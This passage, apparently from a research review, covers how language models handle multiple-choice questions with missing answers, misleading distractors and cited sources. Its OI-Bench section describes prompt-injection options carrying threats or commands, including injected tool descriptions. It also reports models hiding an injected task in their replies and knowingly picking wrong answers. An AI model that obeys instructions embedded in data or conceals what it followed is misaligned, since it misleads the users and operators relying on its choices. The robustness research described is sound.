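*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) uses a better test, made of pairs of questions that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have opposite answers. A model that ignores the question gets half of these right. Twelve models ranked almost the same on the 820 paired questions as on the original tests (Kendall's τ of 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the prompt), so none of them ranked where it did mainly because of clues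 in the options. But the rankings would not show whether all the models relied on those clues equally. These were also open models from 2023 and 2024, which could infer much less from a list of options than GPT-5.6 can.

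## What models do when no listed answer is right

If a test writer removes the correct answer from a question, the model should reject all the remaining options. For example, a question that asks for a renewable energy source might offer only "Coal", "Oil" and "Natural gas". Researchers create such questions in two ways. Some replace the correct answer with an abstention option such as "None of the above", which the model can choose to reject the others. Others leave only wrong answers, so the model has to object in its own words or give a special reply that the instructions allow.

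### "None of the above" as the right answer

Replacing the correct answer works only if the remaining options are clearly wrong. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. If "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to select the MMLU questions with a single definite answer. Its judgments matched people's on 72.4% of a 200-question sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

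They then gave 28 models, released between late 2023 and early 2025, three versions of each question: the original, one with "None of the above" replacing the correct answer, and one with it replacing a random wrong answer. The models reasoned step by step.

| Accuracy (%) | Original question | "None of the above" replaces the gold answer | "None of the above" replaces a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
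| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |

Twenty of the 28 models lost between 30 and 50 points when "None of the above" was right, and Claude 3 Haiku scored below chance. The loss was only about 6 points when the option was a wrong answer. Students also do worse when "None of the above" is right, but by less. In an experiment by David DiBattista and colleagues, which Tam and colleagues cite, their average scores fell from 61% to 42%.

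The loss was 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics, though the paper's abstract gives lower figures for both. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and detect that it is missing, whereas in ethics it has to assess each option on its merits.

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which removes the correct answer from a quarter of four-option questions. Across six tests, 18 open models lost an average of about 12 points. Tam and colleagues' averages would give a roughly similar loss of 14.5 points, with 38.8 points lost on the quarter of questions missing the correct answer and 6.4 on the rest. A third of that total would come from questions that still list the correct answer.

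Qwen2.5-7B lost the most accuracy, 19.7 points, and a version of Qwen 7B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost the least, 7.3. Elhady and colleagues take this as a sign that better reasoning helps, but the reasoning version started 14 points lower and ended at 53.4%, almost level with Qwen2.5-7B at 54.9%. On three tests from the MMLU family, step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the average loss, which was 5.6 points without it and 5.2 with it.

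Training can teach a model to choose "None of the above" when it is right, but can also make the model less accurate when another option is right. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all three versions of MMLU's training questions, using pairs of right and wrong replies. Compared with a copy trained only on ordinary questions, the model was more accurate where "None of the above" was right (57.7% against 28.5%) and less accurate where it was a distractor (54.7% against 64.1%). Its average across the two cases was 56.2%, against 46.3% for the copy. A model that always chose "None of the above" would average 50%, so some of the gain may come from choosing that option more often regardless of the question. The same trade-off appeared on GPQA, which the model had not trained on. Accuracy there rose from 18.2% to 38.9% where "None of the above" was right and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% where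 it was a distractor.

### More wrong answers, fewer rejections

Guo, Yan and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with "None of the above" in place of the correct answer. The table compares the two versions on the JAMA cases, where the K options include "None of the above".

| Correct responses (%) | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models, gold answer listed | 71.1 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
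| Average of 17 models, "None of the above" correct | 55.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2, gold answer listed | 90.0 | 83.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2, "None of the above" correct | 83.8 | 63.0 | 50.7 |

Adding two distractors lowered GPT-5.2's score by 33 percentage points when the gold answer was missing, nearly three times the drop when it was present. At K = 4, the average model did no better than blind guessing. The difference also appears in log-odds, where the average fell by 1.28 nats without the gold answer and 0.80 with it, so it isn't just a product of measuring in percentage points.

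We would expect a steep fall if a model rejects the list only when every option scores below some fixed bar. Suppose each distractor falls below the bar with probability r, independently of the others. The model then rejects the list with probability

$$P(\text{reject}) = r^{K-1}$$

On MedMCQA, GPT-5.2 rejected a single distractor 80.8% of the time. The formula predicts 65% for two distractors and 53% for three, and the measured rates were 66.0% and 51.5%. On the JAMA cases, it predicts 70% and 59%, but the measured rates were 63.0% and 50.7%. Overlapping errors would raise the measured rates above the prediction, so the lower JAMA rates may mean that a longer list makes GPT-5.2 slightly more likely to accept any given wrong answer. But with 400 questions, sampling error could account for several points. When the list includes the gold answer, a distractor has to beat that answer's score,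 which is usually well above the threshold for accepting an answer, so each extra distractor lowers accuracy less.

### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

The wording of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. With three distractors from a JAMA case, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time when the option read "None of the above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Average abstention rates across all 17 models followed the same order on all three question sets. Tam and colleagues found that Llama 8B chose the right option 32.3% of the time when it read "None of the above" and 13.4% when it read "Answer not found".

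Guo, Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern as a reluctance to admit uncertainty. Part of it may instead come from the literal meaning of the options. If a model can identify the correct diagnosis but it isn't listed, "None of the above" is true and "I don't know" is false. This would not justify choosing a wrong diagnosis instead, as GPT-5.2 did in three-quarters of those cases.

They also offered both options together, with instructions to choose "None of the above" after ruling out every answer and "I don't know" when unsure. On average, models chose "I don't know" in 5–9% of cases and a wrong answer in 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. The extra option sometimes made models choose wrong answers more often. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose by 3 points, or about 12 questions, on the JAMA cases, but fell by 2 points on MedQA.

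### The humility deficit

Guo, Yan and colleagues report that the gap between accuracy and abstention, which they call the humility deficit, grows with model size. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, the gap was 23 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 39 for the largest. It was 0.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 36 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The trend is less general than the paper suggests. The gap stayed between 23 and 26 points across the four Qwen 3 models, which range from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and it was smaller for GPT-5.2 (28 points) than for the older GPT-4o (39). The paper's discussion section describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's results it had the highest on the JAMA cases.

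The measure also favours weak models. A blind guesser is right equally often whether the correct option is the gold answer or "None of the above", so its deficit is zero. That is why Llama 3.2 1B, with 24.4% accuracy and 24.0% abstention, has almost no deficit. If a model learns more medicine without getting better at rejecting lists, its deficit will grow even if its abstention rate never falls. Abstention rates are better evidence that the problem worsens with scale, and in one family they did fall as the models got larger. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 42.5% of the lists, and the 70B version rejected 31.7%.

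Step-by-step reasoning did little to improve accuracy, but it raised average abstention by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases.

### Choosing the least wrong option

These failures may occur because models choose the option they rank highest without checking whether it is right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* and tested it on models from 2023 and 2024. They kept only the MMLU and MedMCQA questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which removes most lucky guesses.

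The paper's best evidence comes from asking about each option separately, as a yes-or-no question. On the MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but also 58% of the wrong ones, though it had chosen none of those wrong options in the multiple-choice version. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer on the same questions, GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B 23%.

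Other tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues are less convincing. They asked models to select every correct option on questions the models had answered wrongly, and the selections included the gold answer 79–94% of the time. A model that selected every option would score 100%. They also replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless text. Models then got 31–58% of the questions right, but guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%.

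If models choose the least wrong option, they should reject a list more easily when its best distractor is weak. Decision models behave this way. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Jev and several other decision models chose "None of the above" in 93–100% of lists made of random wrong options. When lists kept the question's own distractors, they chose it in 79–88% of cases on HotpotQA and only 7–37% on a test based on the European Court of Human Rights. When the lists had no abstention option, the models' average confidence in their wrong choices was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the test, so a missing answer does not reliably produce a low probability. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) similarly found that the confidence of six models that answer questions about videos hardly changed when the right answer was removed.

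These decision models reject lists of obviously wrong options almost every time, so the strict version of the hypothesis, in which models have no minimum standard for accepting an answer, is wrong at least for them. The results fit better with a minimum standard that plausible distractors often meet.

Arithmetic is an exception, because models barely prefer the least wrong sum even though it is easy to define. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) offered models two wrong totals for each addition problem. When GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B picked one, they chose the total closer to the truth only 53–55% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so plausibility seems to have had little influence on their choices.

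### When the prompt demands a choice

The most obvious explanation for models choosing a wrong option is that they were following the prompt, which told them to "Respond solely with A or B". Góral and colleagues gave credit if a model objected or wrote the correct sum anyway. They tested each problem with a warning that the answer might be missing, with no hint, and with an instruction to choose exactly one option.

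| Lists rejected (%) | Warned | No hint | Ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 65 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 43 | 92 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, trained on human feedback | 53 | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99 | 92 | 95 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-trained | 30 | 12 | 43 |
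| DeepSeekMath-7B, trained on human feedback | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All of these models could add, scoring between 86% and 100% when the right total was listed. Góral and colleagues conclude that training a model to be helpful can weaken its judgement, since the base models usually rejected more lists than the trained ones. But rejecting the list meant breaking the instruction about A and B, and base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so their high scores may partly reflect not following the prompt. DeepSeekMath also goes against the trend, because its judgement fully recovered after training on human feedback.

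Other tests in the study point to obedience more directly. When Góral and colleagues dropped the words "Respond solely with A or B" in one test, the share of rejected lists rose from 9% to 84% for prompts with no hint, and from 0% to 95% for prompts that ordered the model to choose. When they replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. In one reply, Claude 3 Haiku correctly worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and then chose 123. GPT-4o never rejected a list of wrong sums without a warning, but it rejected 88% of lists in which both options were unsafe or clearly bad advice.

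People also sometimes choose a listed answer when none is right. Fifty volunteers answered 30 addition problems, three of which had no right option, and could type any reply. They spotted an average of two of the three, and 14 spotted none.

"None of the above" was a permitted answer in both Tam and colleagues' experiment and the medical one, so obedience cannot explain the failures there. The models may instead have learned to expect one of the other options to be right. Only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions already include such an option, and if exam questions in training data are similar, a model has had little reason to choose it.

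### Newer models

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the gold answer from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and made rejection easy by telling models to reply ABSTAIN if no option was valid. The prompt also said that a right answer scored 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. To separate failure to reject from not knowing the answer, they looked at the questions that each model had solved in all three ordinary runs.

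| % | Accuracy, gold answer listed | Lists rejected, gold answer removed | Wrong option chosen on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 88.4 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 90.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5 | 85.6 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 79.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3 | 69.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1 | 47.8 | 45.5 |

The newer models do much better than GPT-4.1 mini, although its ordinary accuracy is almost the same as theirs. Some of the remaining answers counted as errors may be correct, since MMLU-Pro labels some correct options as wrong and Kim and Jung's filter may have missed a few.

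The wording of the instruction had a large effect. When the prompt stated the scoring but did not mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it reliably solved, instead of 9%. The size of the penalty had little effect. With a penalty of p points, choosing an option is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds p/(4 + p), which is 11% for half a point and 33% for two points. Yet raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed error rates by less than 2 percentage points. Either the models ignored the scoring, or they were so confident in their wrong choices that it made no difference.

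Mathematics is probably the easiest case. On 340 MMLU questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. The MMLU lists had three wrong options left and the MMLU-Pro lists had nine, so the difference in length should have made the rate lower on MMLU.

Eltahir and colleagues tested more recent models, again with little or no reasoning. They removed the answers to two QuALITY questions in every group of five. In the ordinary format, with "none of these" printed as an option, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 10% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3-32B answered 52%. In the pooled format, where only the instructions mentioned that a question might have no answer, they answered 17% and 99%. Accuracy did not reliably predict how often a model answered unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite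 both scored about 75% on the answerable pooled questions, but they answered 28% and 70% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash also declined 18% of the answerable questions when it had the printed option.

A model may choose the abstention option without having ruled out the others. *RealFin* (2026) tested this with finance questions that left out necessary information, which made "none of the above" the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and two specialised finance models chose it on more than 85% of the English questions, but their written reasoning supported the choice only 8–30% of the time.

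## Options written to mislead the model

A writer can steer a language model toward a wrong answer in three ways. The first is to write an option that states a tempting falsehood, such as "Clean-burning natural gas, a green energy source" in a question about renewable energy. The second is to write an option that contains an instruction to choose it and is unrelated to energy. The third is to leave the options unchanged and add a claim to the prompt that a trusted source, such as an expert, chose a wrong option, such as "Coal". Decoys are a separate case because they make another option look better instead of attracting the model themselves.

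### Searching for distractors that fool a model

Writers usually create plausible distractors by guessing what will tempt a test-taker, but an automatic search can find them by trying candidates on a model until one works. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this method on questions from MedQA and MedMCQA in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*. They replaced one distractor with the name of another drug or disease, taken from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases, and gave the model the altered question. The attack succeeded if the model had answered the original question correctly but got the altered one wrong.

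The search draws names at random but weights them by their distance from the gold answer in an embedding, a map that places terms with similar meanings close together:

$$p_j = \frac{h(g, e_j)^n}{\sum_i h(g, e_i)^n}$$

Here h is the distance between the gold answer g and the candidate name e. Names close to g are more likely to be chosen when n is negative, distant names are more likely when n is positive, and all names are equally likely when n = 0.

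With eight tries per question and sampling weighted toward names close to the answer, the search fooled the medical model Palmyra-Med-20B on 48.4% of the MedMCQA disease questions it had answered correctly, lowering its accuracy from 62.4% to about 32%. This is a worst case, since a question counts as a failure if any of the eight names fools the model. Eight names drawn at random fooled it 41.1% of the time, so most of the effect came from repeated attempts, and the weighting added little. A single weighted try succeeded 20.1% of the time. Eight independent tries at that rate would succeed 83% of the time, so many of the model's answers must have been robust to nearly any disease name.

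The search excluded the gold answer from the list of names but did not check whether a new name was also correct. In one successful attack, the new name was "diabetes" and the gold answer was "diabetes II", so choosing "diabetes" was hardly an error.

Xian and colleagues did not directly test whether distractors found on one model fool another. A few obscure names, such as n-acetylglucosamine, succeeded repeatedly on all their models, which they interpret as a sign of transfer. But a search that favours distant names keeps returning the same few, so those names would top any list of successes.

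Bonifazi, Buratti and Marchetti built GradQuiz, which writes wrong options using a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. GradQuiz cut Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 67% on MMLU and 49% on OpenTriviaQA. It also lowered the accuracy of proprietary models. Outsiders can't compute gradients for those models, so the options must have come from another model's gradients. The new options did not make the questions harder for students working without a language model.

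Whether misleading text transfers between models may depend on which model it was optimised against. *SEEM* (2025) altered descriptions of software tools to make a model select them. Descriptions optimised against GPT-3.5 also worked on the smaller Llama and Vicuna models, but descriptions optimised against those models had little effect on GPT-3.5.

### Options that carry an instruction

Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OI-Bench*, tested instructions hidden in options. They took 1,000 questions each from MMLU, HellaSwag and LogiQA, a set of logic problems from civil service exams. They left the question and its four options unchanged and added a fifth option that contained only a directive to choose it. The 16 directives belong to four families:

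- social compliance, which appeals to authority or expertise
- bonus framing, which offers a reward
- threat framing, which attaches bad consequences to any other choice
- instructional interference, which covers plain commands, flattery and similar disruptions

They ran 12 models from 2025 and measured the damage in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong after the fifth option appears, whichever wrong option the model picks. The accuracy drop is the accuracy with four options minus the accuracy with five:

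$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{\text{right before}} \qquad \text{AD} = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}$$

The models averaged 80.4% accuracy without the extra option. Threats did the most harm, turning 19.8% of right answers wrong. That alone would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, but it fell by only 10.9 because some wrong answers became right.

The table also includes two tests closer to practical use, run on four of the models. In the first, the model chose among ten software tools for each of 995 requests, and the directive appeared as an eleventh tool. In the second, it judged which of two replies was better for each of 1,316 cases, and the directive appeared as a third reply. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the accuracy drop in points.

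| | Questions, 12 models | Tool selection, 4 models | Judging, 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social compliance | 9.2%, 2.0 | 5.0%, 1.7 | 10.3%, 0.9 |
| Bonus framing | 12.7%, 4.8 | 10.2%, 5.8 | 13.5%, 2.4 |
| Threat framing | 19.8%, 10.9 | 16.4%, 10.3 | 18.2%, 5.5 |
| Instructional interference | 13.6%, 5.7 | 9.4%, 5.3 | 12.9%, 1.3 |

The family averages combine very different effects. One of the four threats lowered average accuracy by 31 points, while another raised it by 1 point.

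The judging results overstate the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 10% of its right judgements to wrong ones under every family of directive, but it chose the injected reply in about 1% of cases or fewer, so most of its changes were switches between the two real replies, which are often close in quality. When threatened, the four models chose the injected reply 9.3% of the time on average. On tool selection the figure was 15.0%, close to the attack success rate, so most of the damage there came from obeying the directive. This matters because tool descriptions often come from outside parties who want models to use their tools.

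Models also differed widely. The table shows results on the questions with threats added.

| % | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy with a threat | Right answers turned wrong | Chose the injected option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4 | 74.3 | 19.7 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 55.5 | 39.1 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.9 | 67.6 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8 | 85.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
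| Grok 4.1 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78.1 | 73.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 69.6 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 40.4 |

A model's accuracy on the ordinary questions is a poor predictor of how well it resists misleading options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second most accurate of the 12 models but also the second most easily diverted by threats.

### Why obeying an option differs from losing to it

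A model picks an ordinary distractor when it rates a wrong option as the best answer to the question. A directive among the options doesn't answer the question, so it works only if the model follows it as an instruction instead of working out which answer is right. Security researchers call this kind of failure prompt injection.

The losses are too large to be caused by competition from an extra option. Under the know-or-guess formula, a fifth option would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by less than 1 point. Under Luce's rule, even an option as strong as the existing distractors would lower it by only 3.5 points. Threats lowered it by 32 points on average, and the most damaging one reduced it from 87.7% to 1.5%.

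One model, asked how long a satellite takes to complete an orbit, derived the correct formula, identified the matching option and then chose the injected option because it seemed safer. More knowledge of physics wouldn't have helped it, whereas a model that picks "Natural gas" as a renewable source would probably do better if it knew more about energy.

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar weakness outside multiple choice. An unrelated task inserted at the end of a prompt lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 60%. Sometimes a model followed the inserted task in its reasoning, but its reply hid this.

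Text scoring should be largely immune to options that contain injected instructions. It scores each option separately, so an instruction could get the highest score only if it were a probable continuation of the question. The method would not protect against a tempting false answer that fits the question well.

### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79.8% with four options and between 85.7% and 87.3% with an injected fifth option, depending on the family of directive. Liou and colleagues suggest that an injected option may occasionally prompt more careful reasoning.

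The gain is too large for that explanation to be convincing. Haiku gained 6 to 7 points overall, even though it lost 4 to 5 points because some right answers became wrong. It must therefore have corrected 10 to 11 points' worth of errors, or about half of the questions it had missed. Guessing again among the other three options would correct only a third of them, and a directive contains no information about the answer.

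Answer formatting is a likelier explanation. The prompt required a final line in a fixed form, and the program marked any reply it couldn't parse as wrong. If Haiku broke the format more often with four options than with five, its starting score would be too low and the extra option would appear to help. Two other results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is easily diverted by threats, also gained 8 points under one of the bonuses. Haiku's gain vanished on tool selection and shrank to between 0.5 and 2 points on judging, though greater care should have improved its scores there too.

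The explanation is unproven because Liou and colleagues do not report how many replies were unreadable in each condition. The two prompts were also nearly identical, so it isn't obvious why one would cause more formatting errors. If the four-option scores are too low for several models, the accuracy drops understate the harm. This problem affects the attack success rate less because it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly and readably.

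### Moving the option and defending against it

The injected option did more harm in one of the first four places than in fifth. When Liou and colleagues swapped it with an ordinary option, the attack success rate rose from 19% to 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 28% to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 16% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. They suggest that a fifth option is unusual for models because most training questions have four. But each swap also moved an ordinary option, sometimes the right answer, to the end, so position bias alone could have caused some of the extra errors.

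They also tried four defences on Qwen3-8B. The first added a warning to the prompt to disregard bait options, and the second used Qwen3Guard, a version of the model trained to detect unsafe input. The other two trained the model on its responses to injected options. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of replies, one that resisted the directive and one that followed it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rewarded replies that a judge model rated as uninfluenced.

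| Right answers turned wrong (%) | Questions | Tool selection | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.3 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| Warning in the prompt | 31.3 | 25.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 34.1 | 37.8 | 30.8 |
| DPO | 15.4 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| PPO | 14.3 | 4.7 | 10.3 |

Training helped, most clearly on tool selection, but it used the same 16 directives as the test, so the model may have learned to recognise those texts rather than to ignore instructions in options generally. The finding that the warning raised the attack success rate is doubtful, because in separate runs on MMLU, LogiQA and HellaSwag the same warning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 1 to 3 points. Qwen3Guard was a weak candidate because even without any injection it chose the right tool only 53% of the time, compared with 71% for the ordinary model.

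### Answers credited to a source

The 2026 audit *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* changed only what the prompt claimed about the options. It used 1,000 questions in each of five languages, with English questions from MMLU-Pro and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu questions from IndicMMLU-Pro. Four models answered every question under 11 prompts, for 220,000 answers in all, giving a letter without reasoning. The claims attributed an answer to a subject expert, most people, another AI assistant, a student, or a source with a stated success rate of 20%, 50% or 90%.

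A simple count of how often models choose the named option would exaggerate the effect, because a model might have chosen it anyway. The audit therefore used the same wrong option for all seven misleading cues on a question. It counted a switch only if the model had picked the gold answer without a cue and then moved to exactly that option:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{gold without the cue, named option with it}}{\text{gold without the cue, readable reply with it}}$$

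GPT-5.4 chose the named option in 21.4% of its replies to the four source cues, but switched to it from a right answer only 10.1% of the time.

| Switch rate (%) | Expert | Most people | Another AI | Student | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
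| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Every model switched answers most often under the expert cue, with an overall switch rate of 41.1%, compared with 12.5% for the majority cue. Accuracy fell to 30% under the expert cue but stayed at about 50% with a neutral sentence of similar length, so the extra text alone didn't cause the fall.

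The audit did not measure the background rate of switching, which is how often models switched from a right answer to the named option after the neutral sentence. This rate is probably low for Claude and Gemma, since each switched only 1.3% of the time under its weakest cue. Qwen's lowest rate was 18.1%, which is too high to support the same estimate. But background switching would affect the expert and majority cues equally, so it can't explain the gap between them.

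Following a source can be reasonable. When the expert cue named the right answer, accuracy rose to 84.9%, and the models had no way to tell that the other claims were false. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the gold answer and 5% to the option the source names, on a question with ten options. If the source is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the evidence favours the named option by nearly 7 to 1, and the model should switch. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the gold answer stays ahead by about 5 to 1. Gemma's switch rate fits this pattern, rising from 1.3% to 58.6% as the stated reliability increases. Qwen's barely changes, so it seems to follow the mention of an option regardless of the source's quality.

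Models also switched more on harder questions, as we would expect if they were less sure of their first answers. In English, the switch rate for the four source cues rose from 6.6% on questions that the other models found easy to 27.8% on those they found hard. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the gap between languages. Claude switched on 3.8% of its right answers in English and on 20–24% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, but the questions in the four Indian languages were harder and were not translations of the English ones. Without a cue, the models averaged 48% accuracy on them, against 62% in English.

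## Methods for making the choice more reliable

Asking a question in a better way can correct errors caused by the order and length of the list of options, which are common when the list is long, but it can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Developers can also change the model itself, by removing some of its weights or by training it on multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing within small groups

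Lin and colleagues tested a method they call hierarchical partitioning, which works like a knockout tournament. A program splits the options into small groups and asks the model to choose one from each. It repeats this with the chosen options until one remains.

If each option had the same score in every list, a tournament would pick the same option as a single choice from the full list, because the highest-scoring option would win its group and every later round. Grouping helps only if the scores depend on the list, for example because the model favours early options.

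Suppose a list has 16 options, with "Natural gas" second, "Solar" thirteenth, and weak options in the other 14 places. On the evidence alone, "Solar" scores 1.5 nats higher than "Natural gas", but an option's score drops by 0.2 nats for each place further down the list. In the full list, "Solar" is 11 places below "Natural gas", which lowers its relative score by 2.2 nats, so "Natural gas" wins by 0.7. If the list is instead split into four groups of four, "Natural gas" wins the first group and "Solar" wins the last. In a final between the four group winners, "Solar" is only three places below "Natural gas", which lowers its relative score by 0.6 nats, so "Solar" wins by 0.9.

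The gold answer now has to win twice, however:

$$A_{\text{grouped}} = P(\text{gold wins its group}) \times P(\text{gold wins the final} \mid \text{it won its group})$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when it chooses from the full list of 16 options. The options are then split into four groups of four, and the winners are compared in a final round. If the correct answer wins its group 90% of the time and then the final 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 72%. If it wins its group only 75% of the time and the final still 80%, accuracy is back to 60%, because an option eliminated in the first round can't be chosen later. The final is also harder than an ordinary four-option question, since each wrong option in it has already beaten three others.

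Lin and colleagues report a gain of about 20 points on both HotpotQA and MIMIC with 160 options, but in their detailed figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the gain from grouping is smaller. The table with those figures also includes their shuffling method.

| HotpotQA, K = 160 | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the full list | 57.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
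| Choosing within groups | 71.0 | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffling the list | 76.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 |

The 42 calls fit a tournament with groups of five, which needs 32 calls in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. The gold answer has to win all four rounds, so an overall accuracy of 71% means it won about 92% of the rounds it was in. Groups of 10 and 20 generally did better than smaller ones, and with groups of 20, a list of 160 needs only two rounds and nine calls, so the setting in the table was probably not the best one. Grouping took less time than 42 calls in sequence would, because the calls within a round can run in parallel.

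Accuracy still fell as the number of options grew, because the correct answer reached the final round less often. Sending more than one option from each group to the next round, as the StartLux models do, reduces the risk of eliminating the correct answer.

### Combining answers from shuffled lists

For the shuffling method, Lin and colleagues put the full list in several random orders and asked the model to choose from each. If all the choices agreed, that was the answer. Otherwise the model chose again from a short list of the options it had picked. The accuracy is therefore

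$$A = P_{\text{only}} + P_{\text{multi}} \times A_{\text{final}}$$

where P_only is the share of questions on which the gold answer is the only option picked, P_multi is the share on which it is one of several, and A_final is how often it wins the last choice in those cases. The average of 5.8 calls fits five shuffles plus a final choice on about three-quarters of the questions.

Shuffling helps because an option near the end of one list may be near the start of another. More shuffles give the gold answer more chances to be picked, but they also give more distractors a chance to reach the final round. A moderate number of shuffles worked best, and larger numbers sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

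The size of the gain is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with five different sets of shuffles, accuracy at 160 options averaged 54.4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. That is 22 points below the figure in the table and lower than the accuracy of a single pass over the full list. They present the repeats as evidence that the result is stable and don't explain the difference. The two runs may have used different settings, but the 19-point gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

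Other researchers average probabilities over the orders instead of collecting choices. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, used the K rotations of a list, made by repeatedly moving the first option to the end, so that every option takes every position once. They averaged each option's log-probability over the rotations and also divided out the model's general preference for certain labels. Before this correction, shuffling the list changed 33% of the answers on two tasks with 20 options. Afterward, it changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other, and accuracy rose for all 11 models on both.

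Trying every rotation of K options requires K passes per question. Each pass includes all K options, so the total option text to process grows with the square of K. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of passes by stopping when more rotations were unlikely to change the answer. In one run, this method used 7.3 of 18 rotations on average and processed 2.2 times as many decisions per second.

Averaging over rotations doesn't completely remove the effect of order, and *IJev* (2026) explains why. Rotation splits the six possible orders of three options into two cycles, one with ABC, BCA and CAB and the other with ACB, CBA and BAC. B directly follows A in two of the three orders in the first cycle and in none in the second. If a model's score for B depends on what comes just before it, the two cycles give different averages. A list of K options has (K − 1)! cycles, about 10¹⁷ for 20 options,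 and averaging over rotations covers only the cycle containing the original order.

### Asking about each option separately

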